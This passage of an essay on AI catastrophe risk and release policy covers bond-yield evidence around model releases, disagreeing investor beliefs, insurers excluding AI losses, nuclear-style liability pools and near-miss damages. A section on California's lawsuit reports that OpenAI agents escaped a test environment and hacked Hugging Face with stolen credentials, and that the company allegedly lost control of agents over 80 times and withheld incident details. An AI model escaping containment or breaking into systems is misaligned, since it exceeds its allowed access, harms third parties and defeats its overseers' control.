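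Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the replies and finds most of them unconvincing. Some critics said that an infinite value for the first extra dollar only means that society should save something, and that the total could be modest. Millner answers that this assumes people can pass wealth to the future with certainty, which a catastrophe could prevent. Others said that physics limits how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner agrees that it may, but argues that consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. The standard damage formulas imply that people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood.

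Only the reply about utility holds up. Millner shows that the theorem fails when the utility function is smooth and has a lowest value, and that sufficiently improbable events then cannot reverse the ranking of two policies. How improbable they must be depends on how bad the worst outcome is. In the collider example, the loss is bounded at 6.5 billion lives, and a probability of one in a million is still enough to reverse the decision.

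Millner adds that summing people's utilities may give an infinite total even if nobody considers a catastrophe infinitely bad. This can happen if there is no upper limit on how risk-averse people can be, because the most fearful few then dominate everyone else. It requires an idealised, infinite population, since a finite number of bounded utilities always has a finite sum, but a small group could still dominate a real society's total. Weitzman came to care less about such technicalities, writing that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman, 2011).

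### What carries over to extinction

Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes includes strange matter and "runaway computer systems". The argument for bounded utility applies directly to human extinction, because the loss has a limit. If only people now alive count, the most that can be lost is all of their lives, so even a stakeholder who is certain of extinction expects a finite loss. The limit is less certain for someone who counts future people. Millner thinks economists have neglected this question, and favours a rule that values a population at its size times the amount by which average welfare exceeds some critical level. Under this rule, extinction is a finite loss, and a higher critical level makes that loss smaller.

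The evidence that limits warming estimates has no counterpart that would put an upper limit on the probability that AI kills everyone. Nordhaus used ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and Millner's limit on warming depends on how slowly the oceans absorb heat.

With a fixed loss and an unknown probability, the expected loss depends only on the average probability. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk is one in a billion, but gives a 1% chance to a theory that puts it at one in a hundred, should use an average of about 1 in 10,000. The unlikely theory accounts for almost all of this average. A possible flaw dominates the collider estimate in the same way, and the effect of a fat tail on an expected loss is similar.

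One stakeholder can therefore still outweigh the rest even when all the possible losses are finite. At the collider's stakes, suppose one person puts the risk at one in a billion and another at 1%. Holding back is better whenever the second person has a weight above about 0.0015%. An infinite loss would lower that threshold to zero, but this makes little practical difference. One stakeholder is much less likely to outweigh the rest when the possible loss is closer in size to the benefit. In the release example with estimates of 1% and 5%, the regulator needs a weight of 37.5% to change the decision.

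Adding beliefs freely to protect against shared mistakes is therefore risky, because a single alarming belief can decide the result under nearly every mixture. Ord and colleagues suggest checking what an estimate implies about smaller, more common disasters. The critic's distribution above implies that about one incident in ten costs more than $100 billion. If 30 comparable incidents had all cost less than that, the record would have had only a 4% chance of occurring under the critic's distribution. It would be evidence against the critic's tail, though not against a thinner tail with the same cap.

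## Treasury bonds: what prices reveal about AI catastrophe

A market price would be a useful check on estimates of how likely a disaster is when nobody has observed one like it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a certain city has a major earthquake within a year, and it sells for $3. A trader who puts the chance at 5% expects to make $2 on each ticket and will buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 1% will sell, which pushes the price down. If traders don't mind risk and interest is negligible, the price implies a probability of about 3%.

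Now suppose the ticket pays $100 if humanity dies out within the year. A buyer could never spend the winnings, so the ticket is worth nothing to them whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.001% or 50%. Sellers would supply it at any price above zero, because no one would be left to collect from them. Its price is therefore zero whatever people believe about the risk.

The opposite ticket, which pays $100 if humanity survives, is more informative, and people already trade it in the form of government bonds. A bond that pays $100 next year is worth something to its owner only if someone is still alive to spend the money.

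### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to find out what investors expect from AI. In an earlier online post, they explain the idea with a loan. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that your income will otherwise stay the same. If you can borrow $10 without interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive. It stops being attractive only when the interest rate reaches 100%, because you would then owe $20 if humanity survived, or $10 on average. If many people thought this way, many would want to borrow and few would want to lend, so interest rates would rise.

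Expecting to be rich has the same effect. Someone whose income is about to multiply has little reason to save today. The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, combines the two:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The discount rate ρ covers impatience and the chance of death. σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, the same role γ and θ play in Jones's models. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the real rate.

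Chow and colleagues put a well-known forecast of AI progress into a version of this model that allows for uncertainty. The forecast gives a 45% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives by 2043. They assumed that such AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise lead to growth of 30% a year. The model predicts a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than the forecast implied or investors were badly wrong.

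But even if investors were sure that transformative AI was coming, a planner could hardly tell from the interest rate whether they expected it to make them rich or kill them. In the same model, raising the chance that such AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The level of the rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody can measure impatience precisely enough to separate it from extinction risk. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought the rise since the pandemic probably came from efforts to fight inflation. If investors expect growth of 1.8%, σ is 1 and impatience alone makes ρ 1%, the formula gives 2.8%, which is already above the observed rate before any risk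 of extinction is added. If people are not impatient at all, the remaining 0.95 points could reflect a yearly extinction risk of 0.95%, or about 25% over 30 years.

The formula also has better evidence for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. For extinction, they have to rely on studies of individuals, such as one finding that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. Such evidence supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that bond traders respond to the risk of everyone dying.

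### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Changes in interest rates are easier to study than their level, because impatience is unlikely to change much from one month to the next. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, last revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi track US government bond yields before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures.

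Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The decline tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access to new models, and it lasted for about six weeks afterward. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

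Andrews and Farboodi then divide the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI progress, using a long-running question about when the first general AI will arrive on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The declines in yields were large and statistically significant only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

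Many other things moved bond yields in those years. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4. To check whether the declines could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi use three tests:

- **Random dates.** They replace the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and count how often the random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one.
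- **Shifted yields.** They keep the release dates but move the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for one lab's release prompting another's, but it means leaving out releases after 7 July 2025.
- **Rank correlation.** They check whether the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast furthest towards an earlier date were also the ones with the largest falls in yields.

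The table shows p-values, which give the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted them to account for testing many bonds at once.

| Test | Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields | All | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Random dates | Faster | 0.007 | 0.040 |
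| Shifted yields | Faster | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Random dates | Slower | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | Slower | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation | All | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence that yields fell over the shorter window is fairly strong, but the evidence that they stayed down for six weeks is much weaker. Leaving out any one release made little difference. Leaving out two or three sometimes made the results statistically insignificant, but yields still fell around the faster releases.

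Oddly, yields did not rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones.

### One fall in yields, many explanations

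In the simplest version of their model, Andrews and Farboodi find that the average release lowered the relevant interest rate by 0.098 percentage points. (They use rates for periods that start ten years ahead, when AI may have had time to affect growth.) They find little sign that a change in uncertainty about growth was responsible, which leaves two terms of the Ramsey rule. With σ at 2, the changes must satisfy

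2 × (change in expected growth) + (change in yearly probability of an extreme outcome) = −0.098.

An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. Bonds are useless in both cases, so we cannot use their prices to tell which one investors expect. The first two rows of the table are Andrews and Farboodi's interpretations, and the other two follow from the same equation.

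| Change in expected yearly growth (points) | Change in yearly probability of an extreme outcome (points) |
|---|---|
| −0.049 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.098 |
| +0.050 | −0.198 |
| −0.099 | +0.100 |

All four rows show the same fall in yields, so a planner can't tell from that fall whether investors became more or less worried about catastrophe.

Andrews and Farboodi can rule out the second row as a complete explanation. They compare an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day. Both would be useless after extinction, so a greater risk of it should reduce both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio for longer maturities changed around the releases, so something else must have changed, possibly expected inflation. This doesn't show how much of the fall in yields, if any, came from a change in the extreme risk.

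The estimates are also suspiciously large. Added up over 30 releases, they imply that expected growth fell by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by about 2.9 points. It would be strange for investors to become that much gloomier about growth during an AI boom. Economists have therefore proposed other explanations, in which yields can fall even when investors expect AI to speed up growth.

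One reason safe interest rates might fall even as AI raises growth is that the gains may be unequal. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect their own wages to fall, so they save more even as the economy booms. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the winners are wealthy people who save much of what they gain. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down even if nobody expects to become poorer.

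AI could also make the government's debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. On those figures, only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year would explain the reported nine-basis-point fall in ten-year yields. The same kind of evidence therefore suggests a 0.049-point fall in expected growth in one model and a small rise in another. If safer debt were the explanation, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi find no strong sign that it did.

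*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares Treasury yields around 24 releases of closed models and 23 releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly ten around the open ones, so the average over all 47 was close to zero. The result for open releases is less certain.

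If the yields reflected fear of extinction, investors would have to have found closed releases reassuring and open ones alarming. Some people worry that users can remove the safeguards from open models, but investors may equally have been thinking about who would profit or how much companies would borrow to run their own models. Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which is hard to reconcile with the main result of Andrews and Farboodi. With so few releases, either pattern could change with more data.

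### A few optimists can change the price of disaster

Even if economists agreed on how to interpret a price, they would still need to know whose beliefs it reflected. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, roughly, an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Chen, Joslin and Tran, 2012) shows that this description can be wrong for rare disasters.

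The main example in Chen and colleagues' 2010 working paper has two kinds of investor and a disaster that would cut everyone's consumption by 40%. Pessimists think the yearly chance is 1.7%, or once in 60 years. Optimists think it is 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years. If pessimists own everything, they will pay about 13 cents for insurance that pays a dollar after a disaster, because a dollar is worth about 7.7 times as much to them when they have just lost 40% of their consumption (1.7 cents × 7.7 is about 13 cents). An outsider who read that price as a probability would overestimate the pessimists' belief nearly eightfold. An outsider who knew the multiple could divide the price by 7.7 and recover the 1.7%.

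That method fails once there are optimists to trade with. They willingly sell insurance for several cents because they think it is worth almost nothing, and buying it leaves the pessimists less exposed to a disaster. When optimists own 20% of the wealth, a dollar after a disaster is worth only 4.2 times as much to the pessimists as a dollar without one, so the insurance costs about 7.1 cents. An outsider who still divided the price by 7.7 would infer a probability of about 0.9%, even though nobody's beliefs have changed and the wealth-weighted average belief is 1.4%. The optimists influence the inferred probability as much as if they owned nearly half the wealth.

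The effect is similar in the stock market. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, falls from 4.7% to 2.7% when optimists own 10% of the wealth, and to 1.7% when they own 20%. Greater fear can even reduce the premium, because pessimists buy more insurance. If their estimate rises from 1.7% to 2.5%, the premium drops below 1% once optimists own more than 8.5% of the wealth. A planner could therefore mistake a low premium for a sign of calm when most investors had become more frightened.

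Optimists who are wrong are also not driven out of the market quickly, because they collect insurance payments every year and lose money only when a disaster happens. Even if the pessimists are right, there is a 43% chance of no disaster in 50 years. In that case, optimists who began with 10% of the wealth would end up with 12.2%.

The example also shows that a disaster people survive affects interest rates in the opposite way to extinction. Savings would be especially valuable after a 40% fall in consumption, so people who fear one save more. In the working paper's formula, the 1.7% risk of such a fall lowers the safe interest rate from about 12.7% to 1.3% when pessimists own everything. A 1.7% risk of extinction would instead raise the rate by about 1.7 points. If investors feared both, the two effects could cancel out, so the interest rate could look normal even if investors were very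 worried.

Nobody can insure against extinction, so people who disagree about its probability would have to trade by borrowing and lending. Suppose σ is 1 and everyone can borrow freely. Extinction risk then raises the interest rate by the average of investors' yearly risk estimates, weighted by their spending. If people who account for 5% of spending put the yearly risk at 10%, and everyone else puts it at 0.1%, the rate rises by about 0.6 percentage points. The worried group borrows to spend more now and repays later, so after ten years without a disaster its share of spending falls to about 1.8%, which reduces its influence on the rate.

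Investors could also bet directly that interest rates will rise. According to Chow and colleagues, a three-point rise in real rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%, so a bet against the fund would make a large profit. But investors would benefit from this bet only if others became worried while there was still time to spend the money. Someone who expects extinction to come without warning has no reason to make the bet, so their belief may hardly affect the price.

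### Can prices narrow the set of reasonable beliefs?

A single extreme estimate can prevent a verdict under the belief-neutral criterion, but bond prices don't give a planner a good impartial reason to drop the most extreme ones. Even in the simple market just described, the interest rate would reveal only one mixture of investors' beliefs, weighted by spending. If those investors are already stakeholders, adding that mixture to the set of beliefs changes nothing, because the set already contains every mixture of stakeholders' beliefs. Replacing the set with that mixture would mean choosing an average after all, and giving the most weight to the people who spend the most.

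Prices can sometimes show that investors as a whole do not hold a belief. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have raised 30-year real rates by 13 percentage points, and nothing like that happened. This is a reason to doubt that most investors expected it, but it is weaker evidence that those who did were wrong. Brunnermeier and colleagues designed their criterion for markets in which some traders have distorted beliefs. Using prices in such a market to decide which beliefs are reasonable would assume away the problem the criterion is meant to solve. It would also tend to exclude pessimists with little influence on prices, whom Brunnermeier and colleagues specifically wanted to include.

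More modestly, a planner could use bond prices to test whether a stakeholder is sincere. Somebody who claims that the yearly risk of extinction is 10% should be keen to borrow at a real rate of 3%, and the planner could ask why they haven't. They may have a good reason, such as being refused a loan or wanting to leave money to their children if extinction doesn't happen.

The catastrophe risk from a single release would move bond yields too little to detect. The $400 billion catastrophe in the original example equals about 1.4% of annual US GDP. If it permanently reduced output by that much, raising its probability from the company's 1% to the regulator's 5% would lower expected growth over ten years by less than 0.006 percentage points a year. With σ at 2, the ten-year yield would fall by about one basis point, a tenth of the movement that Andrews and Farboodi found around a typical release.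 Insurance prices would be a better source of probability estimates for a catastrophe of that size, since most buyers would survive to collect, but insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI.

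## Insurance and liability: losses larger than anyone can pay

Insurers can price house fires because they have records of many past fires, one fire rarely causes another far away, and the loss can't exceed the value of the house and its contents. An AI catastrophe could hit thousands of customers at once, and nobody knows how large the loss could be.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The insurer expects ten fires and $3 million in claims. If the fires are independent, the chance of more than 20 is about 1 in 600, so $6 million is almost always enough. Now suppose the houses stand so close together that any fire would destroy all of them, and the yearly chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000. Expected claims are still $3 million a year, but the insurer would need $3 billion on hand, which would take 1,000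 years to collect from premiums of $3 million a year.

AI can cause losses that would otherwise occur independently to happen at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate how often this happens. For catastrophes, they may not know which kinds of harm to count. *Dark Speculation* contrasts this with a drug regulator, who knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often a new drug causes it.

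An insurer can limit its losses by capping what a policy pays, but the premium is then a poor guide to the risk of the largest disasters. A policy capped at $500 million pays the same after a $400 billion incident as after a $500 million one. Its premium therefore reflects the chance of reaching the cap, and two insurers could charge the same premium while disagreeing completely about how likely larger losses are.

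### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude such losses. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims from any use of AI.

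In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers use, introduced standard wording for three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. By April five large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed to adopt these forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By mid-2026 a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states.

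Insurers have not settled on a common approach. In July a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought it was too early to know how broad AI exclusions would be or which kinds of policy would contain them. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini, 2026). By November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

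Specialist cover may fill part of the gap. Insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies about 20 years ago, and a large market in separate cyber policies then developed. The chief executive of Testudo, one of the firms entering the AI liability market, told S&P Global in February 2026 that the firm wanted to start underwriting early. But even ordinary AI claims can be very large. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated, three times the largest liability policy that private insurers sell for a US nuclear site. Policies that large would cover almost none of a $400 billion catastrophe.

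A planner can't infer from the exclusions that insurers estimate the risk to be high. An insurer that thinks the chance of a claim could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% may decline to sell a policy because, if the higher figure were right, it would lose money at any price low enough to attract buyers. The standard exclusions also apply mainly to businesses that use generative AI, so even a price for the excluded coverage would be little help in estimating a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe.

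### When a company can't pay for the harm

Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion can pay at most that amount before going bankrupt, so its expected payment is only 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million. If the release would bring a benefit of $5 billion, all of it to the company, the company would expect to gain $4.9 billion, while society as a whole would expect a net loss of $5 billion.

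The company accepts the regulator's estimate but still releases the model too readily, and insurance would not reveal the problem. The company has no reason to buy more than $100 billion of cover, because any more would protect only the victims. Excluding the insurer's costs, the premium would be $100 million, one hundredth of the expected harm.

Disagreement about the risk causes a separate problem. The table shows what the company expects to pay if it accepts the regulator's estimate of 0.1% and if it thinks the chance is only 0.02%.

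| Arrangement | Company believes 0.1% | Company believes 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Company could pay the whole loss | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Company can pay at most $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| Regulator charges the expected harm in advance, at 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The company stands to gain $5 billion, so it holds the model back only when it expects to pay more than that. An optimistic company would release the model even if it could pay for all the harm. A company that shared the regulator's belief would also release it, because its limited ability to pay would keep its expected payment below $5 billion. Correcting only the optimism or only the inability to pay would therefore not prevent the release.

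The belief-neutral criterion corrects for limited liability because it counts the whole $10 trillion loss, no matter who would pay, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about probability. The break-even probability is 0.05%. Holding back is therefore better if everyone puts the chance at 0.1%, but the criterion gives no verdict if the company sincerely believes it is 0.02% and the others still say 0.1%.

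An advance charge works in the table because a company worth $100 billion can pay $10 billion now but could never pay $10 trillion later. Guerreiro and colleagues study this limit on what a developer can pay in an appendix to their model of staged release, where a developer's tax can't exceed its revenue. In the earlier example, a licence sells for 8 and has a 20% chance of doing 50 units of harm to other people. A tax on actual harm would then take at most 8, so the developer would expect to pay 1.6 per licence instead of 10. It would release the system to everyone, even if it shared society's beliefs.

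Charging for the expected harm in advance would take the whole price of 8, leaving the developer with only its own small share of the harm, so it would not choose a general release. It would still run too large a trial, because each test user would cost it 0.1 but cost society 2.1. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that limited liability strengthens the case for acting before the harm occurs, through compulsory insurance, advance taxes or approval. All of these require someone to estimate the risk beforehand.

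### How the United States insures nuclear power

Nuclear power has had the same problem since the 1950s. An accident could cost more than any operator or insurer could pay, and insurers had few past accidents from which to calculate premiums. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some compensation and limits what the industry has to pay. Congress has since extended it through 2065.

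The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability cover for the site, the most the market offers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge brings total cover to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above that limit, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

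Only the private policy has a price based on an estimate of the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the $500 million the policy covers. The insurers presumably think the yearly chance of having to pay the full amount is lower than this, since the premium must also cover smaller claims and the insurers' own costs. Nobody has to estimate a probability in advance for the shared layer, because owners pay only after an accident. The largest payout so far was about $71 million, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so we can't tell from the record whether anyone has judged the larger risks correctly.

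Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it protects owners from the cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, even with three reactors involved. Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims a secure source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might provide slowly or not at all. Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

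The size of the subsidy depends on the disputed probability. Suppose an accident at a single reactor would cost $90 billion, which is $73.7 billion above the limit. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in a million, the expected uncovered harm is about $74,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is about $7.4 million a year, almost seven times the premium. Even without the limit, an owner worth $10 billion could pay no more than $10 billion, so the pool would provide more compensation than unlimited liability would.

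The nuclear arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because far fewer companies could share the cost. Six developers paying $158 million each would raise less than $1 billion. To cover the $400 billion catastrophe in the original example, each would have to contribute about $67 billion.

Friedman (2025) nevertheless proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophes, partly so that they will monitor each other. This could make some of their disagreements about risk useful. A developer that is confident in its own safeguards may be much less confident in a rival's, and it would have a financial reason to object to the rival's release. How much a risky release costs a developer would then depend partly on its competitors' beliefs, although competitors may also exaggerate a risk to delay a better product.

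### Whose estimate would set the price?

The simplest legal change is strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was not careless. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply this to catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, but the company could not pay any more than before. Its own estimate of the risk would still determine how much the threat of a lawsuit influenced its decision to deploy. The company might also expect to escape payment because, as Guerreiro and colleagues note, it can be hard to trace harm to a particular model.

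Compulsory insurance would replace the company's estimate of the risk with an insurer's, but companies would tend to choose the most optimistic insurer. If three insurers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.5%, they would charge $20 million, $100 million and $500 million for $100 billion of cover, before costs, and the company would buy the $20 million policy. Regulators would also have to check the insurer's finances, because an insurer with only $50 billion could not pay the full claim. They could require cover for the whole $10 trillion loss, but if nobody sold such a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban on deployment. Insurers could still be useful for smaller losses by inspecting safeguards and charging careful customers less.

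**Punitive damages for near misses** would make developers pay more than the actual harm when a smaller incident revealed a larger danger. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema that courts should make developers pay for creating the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, because they can't make them pay for the catastrophe itself. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss and a 20% chance of causing a related but minor incident. Damages of $50 billion after the minor incident would give an expected payment of 20% × $50 billion = $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe (0.1% × $10 trillion). A company worth $100 billion could pay those damages.

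If the minor incident had only a 2% chance, the damages would have to be $500 billion, which the company could not pay. For damages to be payable, near misses must outnumber disasters by at least the ratio of the loss to the company's wealth, which here is 100 to 1. This approach would therefore work poorly for disasters that come without warning.

A court would have to estimate the risk that the incident revealed, but the company's own estimate would still determine whether the threat of damages deterred it. If the company thought the minor incident had a 4% chance instead of 20%, it would expect to pay $2 billion and would release the model for a gain of $5 billion. Near-miss damages can thus correct for limited liability but not for a company's optimism about the risk.

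Making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents could also encourage the wrong kind of safety research. Chen and Hua, in a 2026 paper in *The Economic Journal*, find that this policy can improve welfare by discouraging companies from giving AI products too much autonomy. But if companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce a fully efficient result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better. If the company in the example had to pay double for ordinary accidents, it would save $2 for every dollar of ordinary harm it prevented, but only one cent for every dollar of expected harm it prevented by making the $10 trillion disaster less likely. A regulator that limited the risk directly would avoid this imbalance, but would have to rely on its own estimate of the risk.

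**A government insurer of last resort** could cover losses that private insurers can't. Cristian Trout has proposed a compulsory scheme in which the government would charge developers a fee based on the risk, as estimated by a survey of experts that includes the developers. In the example, estimates of 0.02% and 0.1% would imply fees of $2 billion and $10 billion. A plain average would imply $6 billion, enough to stop a release worth $5 billion. The fee would discourage a dangerous release even if the disaster left nobody to compensate. But the scheme would have to combine the experts' answers into one number, so people would again disagree about how to weight them. The belief-neutral criterion doesn't determine which fee between $2 billion and $10 billion to charge.

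The US government already insures some private organisations in this way. It covers the full liability of the contractors that run Department of Energy nuclear sites. The law currently limits that liability to $16.6 billion per accident within the country. Because the contractors would not pay the damages, the law lets the department fine them for safety violations and allows criminal penalties for employees who knowingly break the rules.

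**Scenario-based underwriting** would give insurers specific events to price. *Dark Speculation* bases the idea on a US terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the amount of explosive and the wind direction. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise as they thought of new dangers.

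If the underwriters considered five separate scenarios, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $400 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year (5 × 0.1% × $400 billion). An analyst who relied only on past events would have estimated zero. *Dark Speculation* argues that the process could also reduce excessive alarm, because people would have to explain how an imagined disaster might happen before the underwriters gave it any weight.

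The underwriters would set the price from their own estimates, but without their usual advantage, experience of similar past claims. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked how much the bomb would cost them, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, but not how likely it was. A cautious regulator could ask several underwriters for probabilities, treat each underwriter as another stakeholder, and test the release under all their estimates instead of the average.

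### California sues OpenAI

A recent lawsuit will test how much the law can do after a smaller incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices were dangerous enough to be a public nuisance.

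California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the disputed practices, return money that people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

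If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI had misled, could produce a far larger sum. Neither method would measure the risk of a catastrophe. If 1 in 10,000 such incidents led to a $400 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $40 million per incident and $3.2 billion for all 80. If the chance were 1 in a million, the total would be $32 million. A court following Weil's approach would have to choose between estimates like these, and the state and the company would have good reason to offer different ones.

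The court orders may therefore matter more than the penalties. A judge can require better isolation of test systems without deciding exactly how likely a catastrophe is. Such an order would also address a danger that a deployment rule could miss, since the agents escaped during testing and not through a public release. Victims of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may suffer only financial losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend negligence law to such losses when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. Breaking into another company's computers seems a clear example of such behavior.

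Large penalties for near misses could discourage companies from looking for or reporting them. California already alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state full details of the incidents the company knew about. If reporting an incident cost a company $40 million, and a hidden incident had a 20% chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper on average.

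## Release decisions at AI companies in 2026: what to do when there is no verdict

AI companies made most of the important release decisions of 2026 themselves, although the US government briefly restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. The companies explained these decisions mainly by the standards that a model or its safeguards had to meet, rather than by comparing a probability of catastrophe with a break-even point. The belief-neutral criterion could easily have given them no verdict, so a deployment rule also needs a default option for when that happens. The companies did not always use the same default.

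### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

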